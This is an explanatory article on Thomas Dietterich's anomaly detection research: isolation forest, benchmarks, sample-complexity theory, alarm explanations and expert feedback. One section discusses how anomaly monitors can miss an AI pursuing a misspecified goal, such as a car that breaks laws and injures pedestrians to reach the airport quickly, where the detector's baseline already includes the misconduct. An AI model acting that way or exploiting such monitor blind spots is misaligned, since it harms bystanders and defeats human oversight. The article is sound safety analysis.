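# Tom Dietterich's research on anomaly detection for safe and robust AI

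## What is anomaly detection, and why does Dietterich think AI safety needs it?

Anomaly detection is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with finding data points that don't fit with the rest. Banks use it to look for fraudulent card payments, network operators to look for intruders, and health agencies to look for disease outbreaks. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2014 to 2016, has worked on it since the early 2010s. He came to the subject late in his career, and the biography in AIhub's *AI profiles an interview with Thomas Dietterich* (2019) gives ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models, as his best-known work. He argues that an AI system acting outside the laboratory, on a road or in an operating theatre,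 needs a way to detect that it has met something new.

Dietterich's standard example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's yearly survey of insects in freshwater streams, where the mix of species shows what pollutants have been in the water. Field workers catch the insects in a net, and someone then has to identify each one at least to genus, which is slow even for an expert. His group set out to automate the identification. According to Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (groups such as a species or a genus), and the group's image classifier reached an accuracy of about 90% on them. The classifier was still no use in the field, because the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect and a net also brings up leaves and trash.

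Dietterich explained in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that the problem came from training, which had divided the space of possible images into 54 regions, one for each taxon. Any image falls into one of these regions, so a picture of a twig gets the name of an insect. The group tried making the classifier abstain when its confidence was low, but the equal error rate was more than 20%. This means that, at the setting where the two error rates were equal, the classifier rejected more than a fifth of the images from the 54 taxa as new and accepted more than a fifth of the images of new things as belonging to those taxa. At a rate of 20%, in a catch of 1,000 items with 800 from the listed taxa, the count would miss 160 good specimens and include 40 false ones.

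### Anomalies, outliers and scores

An anomaly is a data point that comes from a different process than the one behind the ordinary data. Points from the ordinary process are called nominal. In the stream survey, insects from the 54 taxa are nominal and the twig is an anomaly. Ting (2010), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest*, quotes an older version of this definition, in which an observation deviates enough "to arouse suspicion" that another mechanism generated it.

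A detector has access only to the measurements, not to the mechanism that produced them, so it looks for outliers, which are statistically unusual points, whatever their cause. Researchers hope that these outliers will be the anomalies, usually because anomalies are few in number and different from everything else, as Liu (2017) put it in *Anomaly detection using isolation*.

Neither condition always holds. A mayfly that lost two legs in the net is an outlier but still a mayfly. Anomalies can also cluster together. Ting describes a card fraudster who makes a short burst of similar transactions. Each transaction has close neighbours, so a method that looks for isolated or sparsely surrounded points will miss it. In an artificial example with a tight cluster of 20 anomalies and 1,000 widely scattered ordinary points, methods based on distance or density ranked the scattered points as more suspicious.

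A detector gives each point an anomaly score, which is higher when the point looks more anomalous. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags every point that scores above it. The false alarm rate is the share of nominal points that the detector flags. Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal point, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the AUC describes the whole ranking, while a deployed system runs at a single threshold, so a detector with a respectable AUC can still raise more false alarms than its operators can handle.

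### Isolation forest

Much of the Oregon State work uses a detector called isolation forest. Most earlier methods built a profile of the normal data and then looked for points outside it. In *Isolation Forest*, Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) looked for anomalies directly, without building a profile. They reasoned that a point unlike the others is easy to separate from them. The procedure, which *RIFT* (2026) describes in detail, is as follows.

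1. Draw a small random sample of the data. The original method uses 256 points, according to *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020).
2. Pick one feature at random, such as body length, and pick a split value at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the sample. Send the points below the value one way and the rest the other way.
3. Do the same again within each group, and keep going until every point is alone, the points left in a group are identical, or the tree reaches a maximum depth.
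4. Count the splits between the top of the tree and the place where a point x ends up. This is its path length, h(x).
5. Grow many such trees from fresh samples and average the path lengths to get E[h(x)].

Among the five values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the first split falls somewhere between 1 and 100. It has a 96 in 99 chance of landing between 4 and 100, which isolates 100 immediately. Isolating 2 then takes at least one more split on each side, because it has neighbours on both sides.

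Path lengths grow with the size of the sample, so the method divides by a typical path length. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, a survey that Ting co-wrote, give the score for a sample of n points as

s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

Here H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, and c(n) is the average path length in a random tree of this kind. For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.25, so a point with a mean depth of 5 scores 2^(−5/10.25), or about 0.71. A point of average depth scores 0.5. Lecture slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce an illustration from the 2008 paper in which 12 random splits isolate an ordinary point and 4 isolate an anomaly. If these were mean depths with samples of 256, the ordinary point would score 0.44 and the anomaly 0.76.

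*Anomaly Detection in Beehives* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that a score close to 1 indicates an anomaly and a score near or below 0.5 indicates a normal point. The score is not a probability, so 0.71 does not mean a 71% chance that the point is an anomaly, and users still have to choose a threshold. Each of the method's splits uses one feature at a time, which Cao and colleagues note can hide anomalies that line up with the axes of a normal cluster.

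### The group and its funding

Dietterich did this research with two colleagues on the Oregon State faculty, Alan Fern and Weng-Keen Wong, and with students including Andrew Emmott, Shubhomoy Das, Md Amran Siddiqui, Si Liu, Risheek Garrepalli and Alex Guyer. His home page lists the funders as DARPA (the US military's research agency), the National Science Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Chinese company Huawei, which made a gift. The page also lists uses for the work that have little to do with AI safety, such as finding failed sensors and new kinds of attack on computer systems.

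The money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was for AI safety. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports a recommended grant of $200,000 from a programme funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. By then the group had chosen isolation forest as fast enough and good enough to build on, partly because it had performed best in the group's own benchmarks.

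### The argument for an alarm

Dietterich first made the safety case in full in his presidential address to the AAAI in February 2016, which appeared in print the following year as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*. He had in mind self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated trading, control of the power grid and autonomous weapons. The part of the address that concerns anomaly detection rests on three premises:

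1. A classifier that learns from a closed list of classes puts every input into a class on the list.
2. Such systems have to work in an open world, that is, a setting with objects, events or hazards that the designers did not list.
3. The classifier's own confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is on the list.

Dietterich concludes that a separate detector should score each input before it reaches the classifier. If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the input and raises an alarm. It should then take a safe action and ask a person for help.

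Dietterich gives two reasons why designers can't solve this problem by writing a longer list. First, nobody can list every condition on which an action depends, or all of its consequences. A car will start if it has fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but only if there is also no potato in the tailpipe, and such conditions have no end. Second, even if a complete model were possible, it would be a bad idea. The error of a learned model rises with its complexity and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need far more data than anyone has. Both reasons seem right, and they hold for any learning system, however large.

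Besides the insects, the group had evidence for the premise about confidence from tests of conformal prediction, a method that attaches a level of confidence to each prediction. Kumar records that as the training data from familiar classes grew, one standard type of classifier became very confident that examples of new classes belonged to the old ones. A neural network that had learned ten classes of photograph made much the same mistake with characters from a computer game.

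In 2016, Dietterich reported discouraging results from a test of the proposed detector on images of letters. The group trained an isolation forest on the letters A and B and then gave it the whole alphabet, so that C to Z were new. It did better than conformal prediction, but to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters it had to reject 50% of the As and Bs. A car that pulled over for half of all familiar objects would be impractical. The group later worked on how to choose the threshold and proved a guarantee on the share of new objects detected, under certain assumptions.

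The last part of the proposal, the safe action, gets less attention than the alarm and may be as hard. In an interview on Kumar's page (which must be later than the date at the top, since it mentions a 2018 conference), Dietterich says it generally helps to remove energy from the system, as when a car slows down and stops at the roadside. But he adds that if the unfamiliar thing is a blanket of snow on an icy road, braking may cause an accident. Asking for help also does little good if the harm comes first. In his 2016 address, Dietterich notes that automated trading runs too fast for people to check each trade.

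### Safety as control

In his more recent talks, Dietterich treats the alarm as one part of a larger scheme. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) begins with ordinary safety engineering. Engineers define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a product is supposed to work. They list the hazards within it, put a margin of safety around each, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The resulting product is robust to the listed hazards but fragile to any others. Optimisation makes this worse, because saving cost and weight pushes a design towards the edge of what is feasible, where a small change in conditions can cause an unforeseen failure.

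Dietterich adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety is a control problem. A system constantly faces disturbances, such as new objects on the road, budget cuts and staff reductions, and a controller has to detect them and compensate. The controller includes the driver, the safety monitor, the team that updates the software, and government regulators. Dietterich says people currently do all of this work, and he asks whether AI can do some of it.

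Dietterich bases this view on what researchers call high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. His *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* gives air traffic control and nuclear power among its examples. People in these organisations assume that their system can fail in ways they have not yet seen, and they treat every anomaly and near miss as a symptom of one of them. Dietterich wants operators of AI systems to do the same and to track the number of anomalies and near misses as key indicators, because these can reveal an unknown type of failure before it hurts anyone.

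*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, defines an anomaly as a departure from expected behaviour that need not be dangerous, and a near miss as an event that almost caused harm, though an event can be both.

Sensors can easily record some near misses, such as when a vehicle brakes or steers violently, or enters a margin that designers have put around a known hazard. Dietterich is more interested in what he calls counterfactual near misses, which such sensors don't detect. For example, a car may be required to stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear, the car measures a gap of more than two metres and logs no problem, even though it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. To detect this, the software needs a causal model of what the pedestrian would otherwise have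 done, which Dietterich lists among the methods that AI still lacks. An anomaly score on the car's inputs is not a substitute for this model, because people step out of the way of cars every day.

In *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021), Dietterich graded how close AI was to this ideal, first for an AI system alone and then for a team of people and AI.

| Task | AI alone | People and AI |
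|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the situation | A | C |
| Detect anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explain them | D | D |
| Improvise a solution | F | D |

The grades are one expert's judgement and are now five years old. By 2025 Dietterich called anomaly detection methods mature, but said none can guarantee to find everything new. The right-hand column still matters for his argument because when an alarm leads to a call for help, a team of people and AI has to handle the problem, and he graded such teams no higher than a C.

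Other writers emphasise the organisation more. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on the same research to argue that good organisational practice can sometimes keep a system safe even when its technical parts are unreliable. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for channels for staff to report near misses with AI, and for routines that turn the reports into changes. On this view, a better detector helps only if somebody has the time and authority to act on what it finds.

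### General-purpose AI and the wrong system

Dietterich does not claim that the scheme carries over easily to general-purpose AI. He notes that the range of possible harms is very wide, that there is no operational design domain outside narrow applications, and that new technology keeps changing what the systems do. He also considers the controller weak, citing the organisations that manage systems after release, the regulatory frameworks, and competition between nations. The lack of an operational design domain is a particular problem for anomaly detection, because an anomaly score measures how far an input departs from nominal data, and it is hard to say what the nominal data are for a product that people may ask about anything. Dietterich does expect large models to improve detection, because their training covers most of what designers know about, but he warns that the knowledge in them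 may be unreliable.

In the interview on Kumar's page, Dietterich says the big risk with AI is the same as with any software, "that we build the wrong system, and so it does the wrong thing". In his reading, HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, did what its programmers had told it to do rather than going rogue.

This is hard to reconcile with the case for an alarm. The detector in the 2016 design responds to unfamiliar inputs, but a capable system can pursue a wrong aim in entirely familiar conditions. In Dietterich's example of a badly specified goal, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible, and the car takes the order literally, breaking laws and injuring pedestrians. It may do so on a familiar road, where nothing would raise the anomaly score. In the address, Dietterich lists misspecified goals as a separate threat to robustness,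 alongside operator error and cyberattack, and sets all three aside.

The wider scheme does somewhat better, because a reckless car would keep entering its safety margins and the count of near misses would reveal this. The research plan on Kumar's page also proposes that systems monitor more variables than their task requires, to detect unknown side effects. But a safety margin protects only against hazards that someone has thought of. And if a system has pursued the wrong aim from the beginning, the data used to define normal behaviour include its misconduct, so a detector trained on those data is unlikely to flag it.

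Researchers who worry more about catastrophe have supported the work, though their support doesn't show that they consider it an answer to that problem. The Future of Life Institute funded it under the title "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group known for its concern that highly capable AI could escape human control, listed a talk by Fern and Dietterich on explaining uncertainty in the programme of its 2016 colloquium on robust and beneficial AI. Both institutes treated the work as a contribution to robustness, as does Dietterich. He also names as a collaborator Dan Hendrycks, who went on to direct the Center for AI Safety.

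## Which anomaly detectors work best, and why?

The Oregon State group preferred isolation forest partly because it had won the group's own comparison of detectors. The group had to build the test problems for that comparison because most earlier papers had tested a new detector either on data from one application, often private, or on data the researchers had made up. An Oregon State project page describes the existing benchmarks as typically "either proprietary or else very artificial". Researchers therefore couldn't compare detectors fairly or find out what made one problem harder than another.

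In 2013 Emmott, Das and colleagues, in *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data*, set four requirements for a benchmark:

1. The nominal points come from a real process, not from a formula such as a bell curve.
2. The anomalies come from a different real process and are not just extreme nominal points.
3. There are many datasets, so that researchers don't end up with detectors that work only on a few.
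4. Each dataset has a known value on several well-defined properties, so that researchers can see what makes detection hard.

The second requirement follows from the definition of an anomaly. If a benchmark counted the most extreme nominal points as anomalies, any method that finds outliers would do well, and the test could not show whether outliers are anomalies.

### How the group built its test problems

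The group started from a public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. It took every dataset with numerical values, at least 1,000 points and no more than 200 features, except time series. This gave 19 parent datasets, on subjects such as handwritten digits, spam, satellite images and wine.

The group then split each parent dataset into nominal points and candidate anomalies. In datasets with two classes, the smaller class supplied the anomalies. For datasets with many classes, the group trained a classifier, found which classes it confused most, and put those on opposite sides to make the task hard. For datasets with a number to predict, such as the strength of concrete, the group split the points at the median. The median split meets the second requirement only loosely, since weak and strong concrete need not come from different processes.

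The group then drew many smaller datasets from each parent while varying four properties.

| Property | How the group measured it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Point difficulty | Probability that a point belongs to the other class, according to a classifier trained on the true labels, averaged over the dataset | Below 0.16, 0.16 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.5, above 0.5 |
| Relative frequency | Share of the points that are anomalies | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% |
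| Clusteredness | Logarithm of the variance of the nominal points divided by that of the anomalies | Below 0 (scattered), above 0 (clustered) |
| Irrelevant features | Growth in the average distance between points after adding noise | None, 1.2 times, 1.5 times, 2 times |

The group made each irrelevant feature by picking a real one and giving every point a value drawn at random from that feature's values. The new feature looks realistic but carries no information about which points are anomalies. Distances between points grow roughly with the square root of the number of features, so doubling the distances takes four times as many features. A dataset with 10 features would therefore need about 30 irrelevant ones added.

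The 2013 study tested six detectors on 4,369 datasets and did not yet vary irrelevant features. Isolation forest was among the best three detectors on 17 of the 19 parent datasets. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) added this fourth property in a longer version under the same title. The 2016 revision, *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, tested eight detectors on 25,685 datasets, for a total of 205,480 runs, and included an artificial parent dataset as a control. Detectors did worse on all 19 real parents than on the artificial one, though the difference was not significant for yeast. This supports the group's distrust of artificial data.

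### How the detectors ranked

The eight detectors work in four ways. Kernel density estimation and Gaussian mixtures estimate how dense the data are in each part of the space. One-class SVM and support vector data description (SVDD) draw a boundary around most of the data. Local outlier factor checks whether a point is further from its neighbours than they are from theirs, while angle-based detection measures the angles between a point's neighbours as seen from that point. These angles vary little for an outlier, because its neighbours all lie in much the same direction. Isolation forest and LODA both use random views of the data, which LODA gets by making histograms along random lines.

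The table gives each detector's average AUC. Emmott and colleagues averaged on the log-odds scale, and the results are converted back to AUC here. The averages leave out datasets on which every detector failed, so they somewhat overstate the detectors' performance.

| Detector | All datasets | No added noise features | Most noise features | Tightly clustered anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
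| Gaussian mixtures | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| LODA | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One-class SVM | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| SVDD | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Isolation forest ranked first overall because it handles irrelevant features best. When the data had no irrelevant features, it ranked fourth and kernel density estimation ranked first. Angle-based detection ranked first in that setting on the study's other measure, average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The inventors of isolation forest had warned that it might fail when only a few of many features matter, but the group found that it did better than the other detectors in that case. Dietterich, Fern and colleagues (2020), in *Advances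 in Anomaly Detection*, suggest that the effect of useless features averages out over a large forest.

The overall ranking thus depends on the mix of problems. Three of the four settings for irrelevant features add noise, and another detector could have won with a different mix, as Emmott and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend isolation forest when the quality of the features is unknown, density or angle-based methods when the user trusts the features, and angle-based detection or local outlier factor when the anomalies form tight clusters. The advice on features seems sound, because someone looking for unknown anomalies can rarely say in advance which features will reveal them.

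The low scores of one-class SVM and SVDD are harder to interpret. The group could not find settings that made them competitive, and concluded that they are difficult to set up rather than poor methods. It did find a better setting for isolation forest, using samples of 2,048 points instead of the usual 256. The comparison therefore partly measures how easy the detectors are to tune, which matters to users but is weaker evidence about the ideas behind them. Dietterich's later talk, *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision*, adds a ninth detector, k-nearest neighbours, which scores a point by its average distance to the points closest to it. On 11,888 datasets, k-nearest neighbours and isolation forest did best, and one-class SVM and SVDD again did worst.

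### How much the choice of detector matters

The choice of detector mattered less than the problem. The group fitted a regression that predicted the AUC of each run (on the log-odds scale) from the parent dataset, the four properties and the detector. It explained 0.50 of the variance. Leaving out the detector lowered this by 0.05, leaving out the four properties by 0.18, and leaving out the parent dataset by 0.24. Of the four properties, only the frequency of anomalies mattered more than the detector, and leaving it out lowered the variance explained by 0.07. For average precision, the four properties accounted for 0.40 and the detector for 0.04.

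So a researcher can make almost any detector come first by choosing the datasets. To show this, Emmott and colleagues kept only four of the parent datasets, and kernel density estimation then came first on AUC and LODA on average precision. They pointed out that most papers use a fairly arbitrary list of datasets, so some published successes may be luck, though they did not accuse anyone of deliberately picking datasets to get a result.

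Two other checks were more discouraging. In the first, the group tested whether each detector beat a random ranking of the points. For 54% of the datasets, all eight detectors failed on AUC, average precision or both at the strictest level, which a random ranking would pass only once in 1,000 tries. At the loosest level, 1 in 20, the figure was still 33%.

Some of these failures are due more to the small size of the datasets than to the detectors. No dataset had more than 6,000 points, so when 0.1% of the points were anomalies, there were at most six, and even a good ranking of so few can be hard to distinguish from chance. The failure rate was 91% at that frequency and 31% when 10% of the points were anomalies. But real anomalies can be far rarer than in any of these datasets. The group cites estimates that in many security applications, only one event in 100,000 or one in a million is an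 anomaly.

For the other check, the group scored each point by its distance from the mean of the data. On average, isolation forest's AUC was about 11% higher than this rule's. Five other detectors were 6% to 8% higher, and the two boundary methods were lower. Isolation forest's average precision was 36% higher than the rule's, so it seems better at putting anomalies near the top of the list. Even so, Emmott and colleagues concluded that most detectors measure roughly the same thing.

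### Why a small sample can be enough

Many detectors improve little after the first 500 to 2,000 examples, according to Dietterich and colleagues. This is surprising because there are two reasons to doubt that any of these methods would work on data with dozens of features. First, all points in such data are far apart, so every point is an outlier in some sense. Second, estimating the density of the data takes a very large number of examples. With d features and N examples, the error of a kernel density estimate shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)). Halving the error therefore takes 2.4 times as many examples with one feature, 11 times as many with 10 features, and more than 11,000 times as many with 50.

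In 2016 Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues offered an explanation in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*. Many good detectors only need an estimate of how often the data fall into certain regions, which the paper calls patterns, rather than the density at each point. A simple example from their slides is a colour or a size. An isolation forest sorts points into boxes defined by a few conditions, such as "length below 5 and weight above 2", and each box is a pattern. Estimating how often a pattern occurs is like taking an opinion poll. A sample of 1,000 gives the share to within about three percentage points, no matter how many features the data have.

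Large boxes naturally contain more points than small ones, so the theory compares each pattern with what chance would give. Let P(h) be the probability that a data point falls in pattern h, and U(h) the probability under a reference distribution, usually one spread evenly over the space. The normalised frequency is

f(h) = P(h) / U(h).

A box that fills 10% of the space but holds 1% of the data has f = 0.1. A pattern h is rare if f(h) is at most τ, a threshold the user picks, and a point is an outlier if it falls in at least one rare pattern. The algorithm estimates f for every pattern from a training sample and flags any point that falls in a pattern whose estimate is at most τ + ε/2, where ε is a margin of error.

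Siddiqui and colleagues proved a PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") for this algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, it flags every outlier and passes every point whose patterns all have a frequency above τ + ε. Points in between may go either way. For a finite set H of patterns, the guarantee holds if the number of training examples satisfies

N ≥ 2 / (ε² U_min²) × ln(2|H| / δ).

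The proof takes two steps. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one, limits the chance that the estimate for a single pattern is off by more than ε/2. Adding up these chances over all the patterns gives the bound. Its terms have very different effects:

- The number of patterns, |H|, appears only inside a logarithm. Going from a million patterns to a billion, with δ at 0.05, raises the requirement by about 40%.
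- The permitted chance of failure, δ, is also inside the logarithm, so greater certainty is cheap.
- The margin of error, ε, appears squared. Halving it takes four times as many examples.
- U_min is the smallest reference probability of any pattern in the set. It also appears squared, and it can dominate everything else.

The paper's stated theorem, N = O((1/ε²)(log|H| + log(1/δ))), leaves out U_min, the smallest share of the space that any pattern covers, which appears only in the proof. Suppose there are a million patterns, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. If every pattern covers at least half of the space, 14,000 examples are enough. If some patterns combine ten conditions that each halve the volume, U_min is about 0.001 and the bound rises to 3.7 billion. The theory therefore guarantees fast learning only for simple patterns that cover a sizable share of the space.

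Isolation forest can split at any value, so its set of possible boxes is infinite. For infinite sets, the paper replaces log|H| with a term that grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the patterns can separate in every possible way. With d features, the VC dimension is 2d for boxes and at most (d² + 3d)/2 for ellipsoids, which suit some density methods. With 50 features, that is 100 for boxes and up to 1,325 for ellipsoids.

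### What the learning curves showed

Siddiqui and colleagues tested whether detectors learn this fast by training them on samples of 16 to 32,768 points and measuring their performance. They used three datasets, with 9, 10 and 50 features, and repeated each measurement 50 times. They grew 250 random trees and limited the number of conditions per pattern to 1, 4, 7 or 10. They scored the test points in three ways: by the usual isolation forest score, by the rarest pattern that contained the point, and by the average over all patterns that contained it.

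In every case performance had settled by about 1,000 examples. The number of features made no visible difference, and patterns with more conditions needed only slightly more examples. Scoring by the rarest pattern, the method in the proof, matched or beat isolation forest on two datasets and was slightly worse on the third. The learning curves agree with the theory in direction but not in size, since those for patterns with ten conditions settled after a tiny fraction of the examples the bound requires. The theory also assumes a fixed set of patterns, whereas isolation forest normally grows its boxes from the same data it uses to count points. Dietterich and colleagues list this gap as needing further work.

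Performance sometimes fell as the sample grew, although more data should not hurt in ordinary supervised learning. On a dataset about the space shuttle, the score that averages over patterns got steadily worse as the sample grew beyond 16 points. Siddiqui and colleagues think the cause is a mismatch between the detector's statistical definition of an outlier and the anomalies labelled in the benchmark. With more data, the detector's results converge on that definition. With small samples the results varied more, and by chance the variation favoured scores that fitted the real anomalies better. For the same reason, patterns with a single condition beat more complex ones on another dataset, regardless of sample size.

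The theory describes how quickly a detector learns to find rare patterns, but it doesn't address whether anomalies fall in those patterns. It also doesn't explain the ranking of detectors. Dietterich and colleagues note that one-class SVM and SVDD also need only moderate amounts of data in theory, but the researchers don't explain why both performed so badly.

### Which conclusions have held up

Later studies have mostly supported the group's preference for isolation forest. The paper *RIFT* compared it with nine other established detectors, and with a new method that the paper introduced, on ADBench, a 2022 collection of datasets. On the smaller datasets, isolation forest had the highest mean AUC, 0.756. K-nearest neighbours, which had tied with it in Dietterich's later talk, reached 0.748. This gap of about 1% is smaller than the variation in isolation forest's AUC between random seeds,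 which was roughly 2%. On the full collection, isolation forest and the new method performed equally well.

The finding that the dataset matters more than the detector has held up even better. In *RIFT*, k-nearest neighbours scored 0.90 and isolation forest 0.64 on a dataset of letters, but they scored 0.76 and 1.00 on one about musk molecules. Emmott and colleagues advised against using the yeast data because every detector failed on 99% of the datasets they drew from it. All 13 methods in the *RIFT* comparison also scored below 0.5 on ADBench's yeast dataset.

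One-class SVM did poorly in the Oregon State group's tests, probably in large part because of how the group set it up. With the default settings of a standard software package, it scored 0.734 in *RIFT*, only slightly behind isolation forest.

The advice to use local outlier factor for clustered anomalies also has a limit, because the method fails once a cluster has more members than the number of neighbours it uses. In an artificial test in *RIFT* with a single tight cluster of anomalies, isolation forest scored 0.956 and local outlier factor 0.365. Emmott and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 3% of the dataset, so no cluster could exceed it in the settings where anomalies made up 1% or less of the data. This may be why the method did well for them.

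Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) criticise such benchmarks most directly, in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*. They tested a rule that scores a point by the share of its features whose values fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the training data. On ADBench this rule came second of five methods, ahead of two that use neural networks, though the differences were not statistically significant. Yet it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, where no single value is extreme. The result resembles the finding by Dietterich's group about distance from the mean, which also misses such anomalies. But the comparison left out isolation forest and k-nearest neighbours, so it does not show that a trivial rule can match the best simple detectors.

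Röchner and colleagues blame averaging over unrelated datasets. They note that in ADBench, local outlier factor ranks low overall but does best on local anomalies, which are unusual only compared with their neighbours. They propose grouping applications into scenarios that share features such as the type of anomaly, how common anomalies are and how fast the system must respond, and comparing detectors only within a scenario. They concede that this could split the field into niche benchmarks, but think broad averages allow only shallow comparisons.

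This criticism also applies to the Oregon State averages, though the group's fourth requirement already reflected a similar concern. In 2013 Emmott and colleagues planned to measure the difficulty, frequency and clustering of a real problem, find the most similar benchmark, and check whether the detector that performed best on that benchmark also performed best on the real problem. The 2016 revision still left the link to real applications for later work. Without that check, the benchmark is better evidence about what makes detection hard than about which detector to use in a particular car or hospital.

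## How can an analyst understand an alarm and correct the detector?

In many uses of anomaly detection, the detector ranks the data, and an analyst works down the list from the top and decides which items to investigate. Most of them are unusual but harmless, such as an employee who suddenly prints and copies a lot for an innocent reason. Astronomers have the same problem with sky surveys. Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly detection in Fink*, describe an earlier search in which 12 experts inspected 150 top-ranked objects and found seven of scientific interest.

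Analysts can also dismiss a real threat that the detector found. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, point out that an item may have thousands of features, with nothing to show which of them gave it a high score. If a detector flags 90% of threats and an analyst recognises 70% of those, together they catch only 63%.

### Showing one feature at a time

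A sequential feature explanation lists an item's features in order of importance to its score. The analyst sees the first feature, then the first two, and so on until they have enough evidence to decide. Siddiqui and colleagues measure the quality of the order by the number of features an analyst must see before recognising an anomaly, so the best possible result is 1.

The order comes from the detector's own estimate of how dense the data are, which must also work for any subset of the features. The study compared four ways to compute it:

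- **Independent marginal** looks at each feature alone and puts the rarest values first.
- **Sequential marginal** starts with the rarest value and then keeps adding the feature that makes the combination so far as rare as possible.
- **Independent dropout** removes each feature in turn and puts first those whose removal makes the rest of the item look most normal.
- **Sequential dropout** does the same, but takes out the chosen feature for good before testing the next.

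The sequential methods can detect unusual combinations of values. An age of six and a height of 180 cm are each ordinary, but not in the same person. Once sequential marginal has listed one of these features, it can add the other because the two values rarely occur together.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated analyst. They trained a separate random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) on the true labels for every subset of features up to a maximum size. Each forest uses the features revealed so far to estimate the probability that an item is normal. The simulated analyst recognises an anomaly when this probability falls to a threshold, and the results are averages over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The test covered more than 10,000 of the group's benchmark datasets, each with 3 to 11 features, and used Gaussian mixtures as the detector.

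All four methods beat a random order. The marginal methods were significantly better than the dropout methods on four of the seven parent datasets and never significantly worse. Siddiqui and colleagues think dropout gives too weak a signal for the first few choices. This makes sense, because an item with several odd values still looks odd after losing one of them.

The sequential methods barely outperformed the independent ones with the real detector. They often did better when the researchers replaced the detector with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, and sequential marginal then came close to the best possible result on all but one parent dataset. An explanation's quality therefore depends heavily on the detector. If an item scores high for an irrelevant reason, the explanation will list irrelevant features first.

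On a set of 620,000 network connections with 41 features, the marginal methods needed to reveal only about one feature on average. But Dietterich, Fern and colleagues call this dataset easy in their slides *Anomaly Detection*. On most of the other data, too, one or two features were enough when chosen optimally. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about anomalies that show up only in a combination of many features.

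The simulated analyst also has an advantage over a person because it has learned from labelled examples what the anomalies look like. The study measured only how fast this simulated analyst recognised real anomalies. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not help an analyst dismiss harmless items faster, although most items on the list are harmless. Showing the most suspicious evidence first might even lead an analyst to treat a false alarm as real, but the study did not test this.

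Alarms from the rare-pattern detectors in the group's theoretical work need little further explanation, because the analyst can read the pattern that triggered each one. An isolation forest score, however, combines boxes from a hundred or more trees, so no single box explains it.

### Learning from the analyst's answers

*Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that learns from each of the analyst's decisions to improve the ranking, which an explanation leaves unchanged. The analyst labels the top-ranked item as an anomaly or as nominal, the method adjusts the detector, and the analyst gets the new top item. This repeats until the query budget runs out, with the aim of finding as many anomalies as possible. The researchers expected the budget to be below 100 queries in most applications.

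The 2016 version changed the weights of the histograms in the LODA detector. Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, applied the method to isolation forest, where every node of every tree gets a weight. Let z be a list with a 1 for each node that an item passes through and a 0 for every other node. The item's score is

score = w · z,

the sum of the weights along its paths. If every weight is −1, this ranks items exactly as an ordinary isolation forest does. Feedback changes the weights but never the trees.

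Let q be the score at a cut-off near the top of the ranking, which the researchers set at the top 3%. A labelled anomaly should score at least q and a labelled nominal item should score below it. The loss ℓ is the amount by which an item falls on the wrong side:

- for an anomaly, ℓ = max(0, q − w · z);
- for a nominal item, ℓ = max(0, w · z − q).

After each answer, the method looks for the weights that minimise

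(C_A / |A|) Σ_A ℓ + (1 / |N|) Σ_N ℓ + C_ξ R(w) + ‖w − w₀‖².

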